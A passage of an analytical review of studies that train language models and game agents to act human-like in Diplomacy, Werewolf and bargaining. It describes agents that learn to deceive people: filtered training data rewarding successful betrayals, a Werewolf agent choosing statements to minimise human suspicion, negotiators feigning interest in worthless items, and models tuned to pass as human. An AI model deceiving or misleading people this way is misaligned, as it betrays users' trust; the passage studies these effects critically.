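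Most players gain centres in the opening, when many are unowned, so the filter keeps a large share of opening messages. It removes most messages from losing players, although the test includes such messages. The training data therefore contains many proposals to divide neutral territory and few attempts to persuade an attacker not to eliminate a player. Reassurance and personal thoughts may be more common in losing players' messages, which would help explain why the gaps on both persisted.

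The paper doesn't specify whether Li and colleagues measured gains from one phase to the next or over the whole year. A power's number of centres changes only after autumn, so a phase-by-phase comparison would have dropped the spring conversations in which players prepared their autumn attacks. Measuring the gain over the whole year would have kept the conversations from both seasons.

The filter also selects for successful betrayal. If Austria promises Italy peace and then takes Venice, it gains a centre, so its false promise enters the training data as an example of effective negotiation. Cicero's designers tried to avoid a related problem by training the model that inferred players' intents on conversations in which the players seemed truthful. Li and colleagues don't describe any filter for honesty. They acknowledge that they didn't check the human messages for toxicity or hate speech,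 which the models could also learn.

Tuning a second set of models on an equal number of randomly chosen turns would show what the filter contributes. It would also be useful to compare the tuned models with the original model when it is prompted to write like a Diplomacy player and given a few human messages as examples. The test prompt includes neither the instruction nor the examples, so prompting alone might achieve as much as a day of training.

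### Training without the board

The printed training example omits the units, supply centres and recent orders that the test prompt includes. If the other training examples omit them too, the models learned to answer without this information and then had to use it in the test.

The person who wrote each reply could see the board and remembered the earlier conversation. In the printed example, the reply approves of a DMZ that the message it answers doesn't mention, presumably because the two players had discussed it earlier. A model trained to reproduce this reply has to mention an agreement it has no way of knowing about. Many such examples could teach a model to invent agreements and moves, and might lead to mistakes like the plan to march from Belgium to Moscow.

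Cicero's messages were consistent with the board more often when its language model received the board and a list of intended moves. Li and colleagues could run a similar comparison by adding the board to their training examples and counting how many proposed moves are legal. Style distance can't show whether more moves are legal, because it counts impossible moves as game moves too.

### Less hedging

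In one appendix, Li and colleagues describe hedging as part of how people negotiate and say that models are too assertive. In the next, they report as progress that tuning reduced hedging and increased the language of commitment, although by their own description of people, these changes make the models less human-like.

The Magistral examples fit this description. Before tuning, it proposed waiting to see how the board developed "before we make any further commitments". After tuning, it assigned targets and proposed finalising orders. The human reply in the training example, by contrast, leaves the question of Sweden open and apologises for doing so.

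The filter might explain the change, since players about to take a province have more reason to settle details. The change might also be an accident of which messages the paper prints, because Li and colleagues don't report a separate count of hedges. They count hedges together with words about commitment in their ethos category. The rate for that category rose in two of the three tuned models, but we can't tell from the total which of the two increased.

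### Tuned models that faced people

Li and colleagues acknowledge that no tuned model in their experiment played a game of Diplomacy. They therefore can't say whether tuning helps a model win or makes it keep its promises, or whether other players would mistake the model for a person. Training on human messages may not be enough for a model to pass as human, since Cicero learned from millions of them and alert opponents could still tell it was an AI.

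The closest experiment with human opponents used Werewolf. For *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 experienced players, who produced 331 annotated games for training. The annotations recorded what was said and the reason for each night action, speech and vote. The researchers added strategy guides and explanations of jargon, such as "Goldwater" for a player the seer has checked and found innocent. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to write out their reasoning before speaking or acting.

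A separate set of 51 human games shows what this training changed. The models were given the same situations as the human players, then voted and judged which side each of the others was on. The figures below are percentages.

| | Villagers' votes that went to a werewolf | Abstentions | Sides judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.5 | 0.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B after supervised tuning | 71.1 | 5.8 | 79.3 |
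| People | 76.7 | 4.8 | 76.1 |

Here the base and tuned versions of one model can be compared directly, and the gains are larger than any in the Diplomacy word counts. The tuned model also abstains about as often as people do, whereas the base model almost never did. But accuracy doesn't show that the model makes the same choices as a person, because two players can be right equally often while suspecting different people.

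Ye and colleagues also had 14 people, who had each played more than a thousand games, play against the models and judge whether each of the other players was a human or an AI. The participants classified GPT-4o correctly 76.6 percent of the time and the supervised model 53.0 percent of the time. A second round of training, based on good and bad decisions in games between models, lowered the latter figure to 48.9 percent.

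Ye and colleagues call the judges' 48.9 percent accuracy on AI players worse than chance, but accuracy on AI players alone has no fixed chance level. It depends on how often judges guess "AI", and a judge who always did so would score 100 percent. The figure should instead be compared with how often the judges mistook a real person for an AI. If that also happened about half of the time, the judges could not distinguish the tuned models from people in this test.

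The gap between GPT-4o and the supervised model is large, but human training data isn't the only difference between them. The detection test didn't include the original Qwen model, so part of the gap could come from the choice of model. Jargon may explain another part, since a player who says "Goldwater" at the right moment sounds experienced and the supervised model was trained on the vocabulary.

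The version with both rounds of training also played 20 games in which it controlled one whole side and people controlled the other. It won five of ten games as the villagers and seven of ten as the werewolves. These 12 wins are consistent with a true win rate between about 36 and 81 percent. They suggest that the model can compete with experienced players, but 20 games are too few to show whether it is stronger than they are.

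### Tuning a model of what people suspect

Researchers can also use human games to train a system to predict people instead of imitating them. In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built an agent for One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version of Werewolf with one night and one vote. They trained a separate network with 25.4 million parameters to estimate how strongly each player suspects every other player, and didn't tune the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

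The network first learned from 5,000 games between language models and then from 184 games between people. Its inputs are the accusations and statements of support made so far, along with labels for the emotion in each speaker's face and voice. Before the agent speaks, a search tries out possible statements and chooses the one that minimises the total suspicion the network expects:

total suspicion = Σⱼ B(j, i)

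Here i is the agent, and B(j, i) is the predicted probability that player j believes i is a werewolf. Gemini then turns the chosen statement into ordinary speech.

Eight volunteers each played ten games with four AI players, drawn at random from five kinds of agent. MultiMind won 42.2 percent of its games and people won 40.0 percent. MultiMind also received the fewest votes from people, 0.19 per game, compared with 0.22 for the next best agent and 0.32 for a simple agent that prompts the language model directly.

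These differences could be due to chance. Each of the 80 games had four AI players, so each kind of agent played about 64 times. The lead over the next best agent is therefore about 12 human votes versus 14. The lead over people in win rate is about two percentage points, but the margin of error on each rate is more than ten points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human games made the agent better at deceiving people and slightly worse against other agents. They used the human-trained network only in games with people and the earlier version only in games between agents, so they tested neither claim directly. Giving half of the volunteers the earlier version would have tested the first. The study also can't show whether the agent passes for a person, because the agent's emotions appeared as text labels beside its statements.

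### Bargaining models

Research on language-model bargaining has mostly left out human opponents. *AgreeMate* (2024) fine-tuned models to haggle as buyers and sellers, then tested 21 models in 52 combinations on 30 scenarios from a Craigslist bargaining dataset. One model played the buyer and another the seller, for up to 15 turns per negotiation. These tests can show which model gets a better price from another model, but a human seller may respond differently to the same offer.

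Training data is another limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reviews three earlier attempts at fine-tuning negotiators and criticises them for small datasets, training on old logs, or optimising a single measure. One used synthetic dialogues, and another used a mix of human text and text generated by GPT-J, an early language model. Models trained on such data may learn other models' habits as well as people's.

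In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data about human preferences. They report that untuned models' strategies often diverge from what people prefer, and that prompting and fine-tuning with their data substantially improve bargaining. But people may prefer a strategy they seldom manage to follow themselves, so a model can match their preferences and still negotiate differently from them.

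Comparing recorded games takes less effort than live play. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) prepared matched pairs of complete Werewolf games for blind evaluation by people. In each pair, the original model controlled all the good players in one game and a tuned version controlled them in the other, against the same kind of opponent. The model was tuned with rewards instead of human transcripts, but the same design would suit the Diplomacy models. It would let people compare each model directly with its untuned version, a comparison that neither of the other Werewolf studies made in its live games.

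### Conflicting results on social media

Experiments with social media posts have had mixed results on whether fine-tuning on human text makes a model sound human. Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning had little effect on realism or even reduced it. Adjusting the models removed some obvious clues, such as hashtag and emoji use, but average word length then became the best way to tell their text from people's.

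*When Detection Fails* (2025) reports the opposite for tweets. In two studies, participants found it harder to recognise a fine-tuned model's tweets than a base model's (p = 0.0007). They were misled by the same clues that had helped them recognise the base model's tweets. Automated detectors' accuracy also fell by nearly 30 percentage points on a version of GPT-4o tuned on a larger set of examples.

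The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement, since the version of GPT-4o tuned on more data was the hardest to detect. The tasks also differ, since Pagan and colleagues could compare each reply with the user's own. They found that settings that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to the user's.

The same trade-off could affect Diplomacy. A tuned model might write "we'll have to see about Sweden" as casually as a person would, when the human player in the same position had agreed to give Sweden up. The judge would find a plausible mix of tactics in both replies, although the two players would then order different moves.

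## How other kinds of training change human-likeness

Fine-tuning on players' messages directly trains a model to copy people. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning train it for other goals, such as pleasing human raters or scoring points in a bargaining game, but they can also make it more or less like people.

### Predicting 10,050 human choices

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether preference tuning makes models better or worse at predicting what people do. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model with the same developer's tuned version. The human decisions came from four kinds of repeated game:

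- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- **Persuasion** (3,180): over 20 rounds, a seller describes products that may be good or bad, and a buyer decides whether to buy each one.
- **Negotiation** (1,182): a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for one item, and either can trade with someone else instead.
- **Matrix games** (3,900): for ten rounds, two players choose between two options at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. In the Battle of the Sexes, both want to make the same choice but prefer different ones.

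At each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, then read the probability it assigned to each possible answer as the next word, without having it write anything. For example, if a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. The researchers then correlated each model's predictions with what people had done, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

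| Setting | Base model wins | Preference-tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The last two rows come from other datasets, in which people played a matrix game only once or chose between two gambles. The tuned models won on both, by about 4.1 to 1 and 2.2 to 1.

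Prompt format does not explain the base models' lead in repeated games. They still won about five times as often as the tuned models, whether both received plain text or both received the tuned model's chat format. Asking the models to predict what a participant had decided didn't help the tuned models either. With that prompt, the base models won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

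### How strong the evidence is

A win for one model over another doesn't show how accurate its predictions were. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose chat version Li and colleagues tested in Diplomacy, the base model's predictions in bargaining had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those decisions. The tuned model's predictions were useless, with a correlation of −0.03.

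The headline count also leaves out about half the possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on valid answers, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. These rules are sensible, but they raise the base models' share of wins from 79 percent (380 of 480 comparisons) to 91 percent.

The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, is valid only if the comparisons are independent, and they aren't, because every pair predicts the same human decisions and 32 of the pairs belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Base models also won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which is better evidence, though the margin in one was only 5 to 3.

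### Approved behaviour and observed behaviour

Shapira and colleagues think preference tuning teaches models what people approve of instead of what they do. Raters tend to prefer fair and cooperative answers, while players bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. In a single decision there are no earlier moves to retaliate against, so what people do is closer to what they approve of.

Their first-round data fit this account, but not strongly. Before there was any history, the tuned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining lead is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

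The account also combines two different standards of good behaviour. For one-shot games, the researchers compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with it than the base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average), and people's choices correlated more strongly still (0.62). But the choice that raters approve of can be the opposite of the equilibrium choice. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is considerate, but the equilibrium is to betray. Checking whether tuned models expect too much cooperation in repeated games would test the account more directly.

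A simpler explanation for part of the base models' lead could be that they are good at continuing patterns. A buyer who has bought in each of the last five rounds will probably buy again, and a model can predict this by repeating the last answer. Comparing the models with a rule that always predicts a repeat would show how much of the lead this explains in persuasion and the matrix games. Repetition can't explain the lead in bargaining, where an acceptance ends the game, so all of a player's earlier answers must have been refusals.

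Preference tuning may not be the only cause. Developers usually train a chat model on example answers before they tune it on preferences, and the two models in each pair differ in both steps. General damage from training is a less likely explanation, because a damaged model should also do worse on one-shot games and lotteries.

All the human participants played against language models. Those in the first three datasets weren't told this, and those in the matrix games were told only that their opponent might be artificial. They might have retaliated more, or less, against another person. In the audit of Cicero, players lied to the program at a higher rate than to each other.

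The test also covers players' choices but not their messages. It suggests that a base model might better predict whether Germany will order its fleet to Sweden, because players in a Diplomacy game build up a long history of favours and betrayals. It doesn't show that the base model would write a more human message to Germany, although Pagan and colleagues found that base models' social media replies were harder to detect than chat models'.

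### Bargaining bots and language drift

Researchers noticed a different problem when they trained negotiators for reward. In the game used in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divide a few books, hats and balls. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and can't see each other's values. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained small neural networks to imitate them.

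The imitators wrote fluently but compromised too easily. The researchers therefore let two copies negotiate and used reinforcement learning to make messages that led to high scores more likely. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from human use, a problem called language drift.

Drift can happen because the reward depends only on the deal. Suppose one agent repeats "ball" three times to ask for three balls, and the other learns to respond correctly. Both score well, so training reinforces the habit, even though it would confuse a human partner. Lewis and colleagues limited the problem by updating only one agent and keeping the other as a fixed imitation of people. After every four reward updates, they gave the agent being trained one update on human conversations.

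With these precautions, little drift remained. The model's perplexity on unseen human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a lower value means the model predicts human text better. The researchers note that the rise could reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

The agents then negotiated with people. Some versions also looked ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages, and sent the message with the best average result.

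| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Ended in a deal | Agent's score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation in negotiations with people holds only for completed deals. When failed negotiations count as zero, both agents trained for reward scored slightly below the plain imitator. They bargained harder, often by rephrasing the same demand, and people walked away. The agents had learned this tactic against a fixed training partner that gave in to it more often than people did.

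The agents also sometimes asked for items that were worthless to them and later "conceded" them. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the two hats first asked for everything except the ball, then settled for the hats, which gave it all 10 points. The researchers describe this as learning to deceive, but they don't report how often it happened, and asking for too much at first is also an ordinary way for people to bargain.

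### Self-play with a larger model

These networks learned English from a few thousand conversations, so they could easily drift away from it. Later studies, including some on negotiation, also found drift in agents trained on conversations with each other. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) applied self-play, in which a model trains on games against itself, to GPT-3.5, a general language model.

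Two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations with above-average scores. They repeated this up to ten times, without using any human conversations. Each player tried to maximise its own points in one version of the game, while both received the combined total in another.

| Results with human partners | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
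|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Combined points | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The model improved mainly because it learned to finish the game. Before training, it often invented items or submitted invalid proposals. In the version with separate points, dividing the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. Liao and colleagues also found that scores in completed deals with people didn't rise as training went on, and they conclude that the model hadn't learned better tactics.

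Fine-tuning on human examples achieved about as much with less effort. GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 against people after fine-tuning on 300 of the human games that Lewis and colleagues collected. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, but a third lowered it to 5.5.

The language changed but stayed clear enough for people to reach deals. When each player kept their own points, conversations became shorter and used fewer different words. When players shared points, conversations became longer. The study doesn't compare these trends with human conversations, so the language could have become more or less human-like. Liao and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist drift better, or that ten rounds were too few for it to appear.

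They also report that the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27 to 6 percent in the version with separate points, and contrast this with the deception that Lewis and colleagues saw. But their count combines false claims about an item's value with impossible offers and broken agreements, so the fall could mostly reflect fewer mistakes. Feigning interest in a worthless item also wouldn't necessarily count as inconsistent.

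Self-play failed in a third version of the game, where one player's gain was the other's loss. The model got better at reaching agreements with itself but not with GPT-4. This resembles the older problem, because the model had adapted to a partner unlike any other.

In a later Werewolf experiment by Ye and colleagues, training on games between models did not make the model easier to spot. But that model had already learned from human games, which may have kept its language familiar.

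### A penalty for leaving human play

Even when players can't exchange messages, Diplomacy has conventions, such as which openings signal an alliance, and an agent that learns only by playing against itself may acquire different conventions from those of human players. DORA, trained this way without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

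Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a remedy. (Several of them also built Cicero, which uses a related planner.) They first train a model to imitate human orders. They then have the agent maximise the value of its moves minus a penalty for differing from that model:

expected value − λ × Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)]

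π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, and τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model assigns to the same action. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Let V(a) be the value of an action, given what the other players are likely to do. To find the best probabilities, set the derivative of the objective to the same constant for every action, since the probabilities must add up to 1. This makes V(a) − λ log[π(a) / τ(a)] equal for all actions, which gives the rule:

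π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(V(a) / λ)

An action's probability is therefore proportional to the probability that a human would choose it times a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose the first of two moves is worth 0 and people choose it 90 percent of the time, while the second is worth 1 and people choose it 10 percent of the time.

| λ | Probability of the second, better move |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
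| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.455 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 |

The agent plays almost like a person at a high λ, mistakes included, and nearly always picks the better move at a low λ. But if the imitation model gives a move zero probability, the agent never plays it at any λ, however valuable it is. The same rule would discourage a private code if it were applied to messages, because people hardly ever write strings like "ball ball ball".

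Shapira and colleagues explain preference tuning with the same formula, replacing the human imitator with the base model and the value of a move with the raters' approval. Staying close to the base model is therefore not enough to preserve its predictions of people. If λ is low, approval still concentrates the probability on a few answers, which may not include retaliation.

### Human-like expectations, stronger play

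Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built, uses more than one λ. To predict what the players will do, it treats them as a mixture of types, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. It chooses its own orders with λ set to 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a higher value makes its openings more varied and more human. It therefore predicts that others will play somewhat like people, but chooses its own orders almost entirely to win.

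The team tested four agents in 200 silent games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a bot was present but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent of the score, and DORA averaged 13 percent; an even share is 14.3 percent. Those two versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins of error are about four points, so the researchers don't claim that Diplodocus beats the best human players, but its lead over DORA is convincing.

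The version with the stronger penalty also remained good at predicting human moves in about 630 games that were not in the imitation model's training data. DORA and another agent without the penalty got worse at this as they trained. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with. These results show that an agent can become much stronger and still predict human play well, though its own orders may not look human, since it plays at a much lower λ than the one it uses to model many of its opponents.

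### DipLLM: better orders and no messages

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to a language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA to play silent Diplomacy. The model reads the board as text and writes only orders.

A player with ten units and about 26 possible orders for each has around 140 trillion combinations to choose from. DipLLM avoids this by choosing one unit's order at a time, with its earlier choices included in the prompt. This change alone raised the score against six copies of DipNet, an older agent, from 0.2 to 9.9 percent, and fine-tuning then raised it to 29.4 percent. A model fine-tuned to choose all its orders at once scored only 0.8 percent.

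*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes DipNet, a model trained on more than 150,000 human games. DipLLM's training data came from games that DipNet played. A planner calculated the value of possible orders, using DipNet as its model of human play, and DipLLM learned to favour the orders with high values. Human preferences have only a weak influence on this training, because Xu and colleagues raise the probability that the human model gives each order to the power of 0.1. If people prefer one move to another by nine to one, the ratio falls to about 1.25 to one before the values of the moves are counted.

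In games among five agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0 percent of the score and Cicero 20.8 percent. Neither used a planner during these games, and Cicero couldn't send messages, so it was not the full system that had played against people. Xu and colleagues also report that DipLLM won more than one game in seven against copies of Cicero that used a planner. However, in an appendix table that appears to describe games against Cicero, DipLLM without a planner won 13.1 percent of games, slightly below one in seven.

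The DipLLM paper says that DipLLM needed only 1.5 percent of Cicero's training data. This figure is an estimate based on the number of graphics processors, because the Cicero paper doesn't give an exact amount of data. The estimate also seems to leave out the human games used to train DipNet, without which DipLLM's training data would not exist.

DipLLM shows that fine-tuning can greatly improve a language model's orders without training it on messages. Li and colleagues instead tuned models on messages and never had them submit orders. Neither study shows whether the skill it didn't train improved or got worse. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether DipLLM predicts human moves or plays well with people, so its higher scores are evidence of skill but not of human-likeness.

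### Choosing between human-likeness and skill

A model used to predict how people will behave, for example to test new rules before a tournament, should reproduce human choices, including bad ones. The results from repeated games suggest starting with a base model. Its scores in the game don't matter, and training it to win could make its predictions worse.

Practice opponents also need human weaknesses, but to varying degrees. A developer could give each simulated player a different λ, so that learners face both careless and strong players. The messages would need separate training, because weakening a player's moves doesn't make its messages sound more human.

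To win among people, an agent needs an accurate model of them, but it doesn't need to share their mistakes. Diplodocus is a good example of this in choosing orders in Diplomacy. An agent that also sends messages has to use language its partners understand and make offers they might accept. The hard bargainers in *Deal or No Deal?* got excellent terms when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach one so often that they would have done slightly better by imitating people. Even this much human-likeness may be unnecessary in a strictly competitive two-player game, as DORA's success in two-player Diplomacy shows.

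A model that copied Diplomacy players perfectly would also copy their false promises, and training a model only to win would not penalize such promises. A builder who wants an agent to keep its promises has to make that a separate goal in the training or the planner, and then check whether the agent's orders match its promises.
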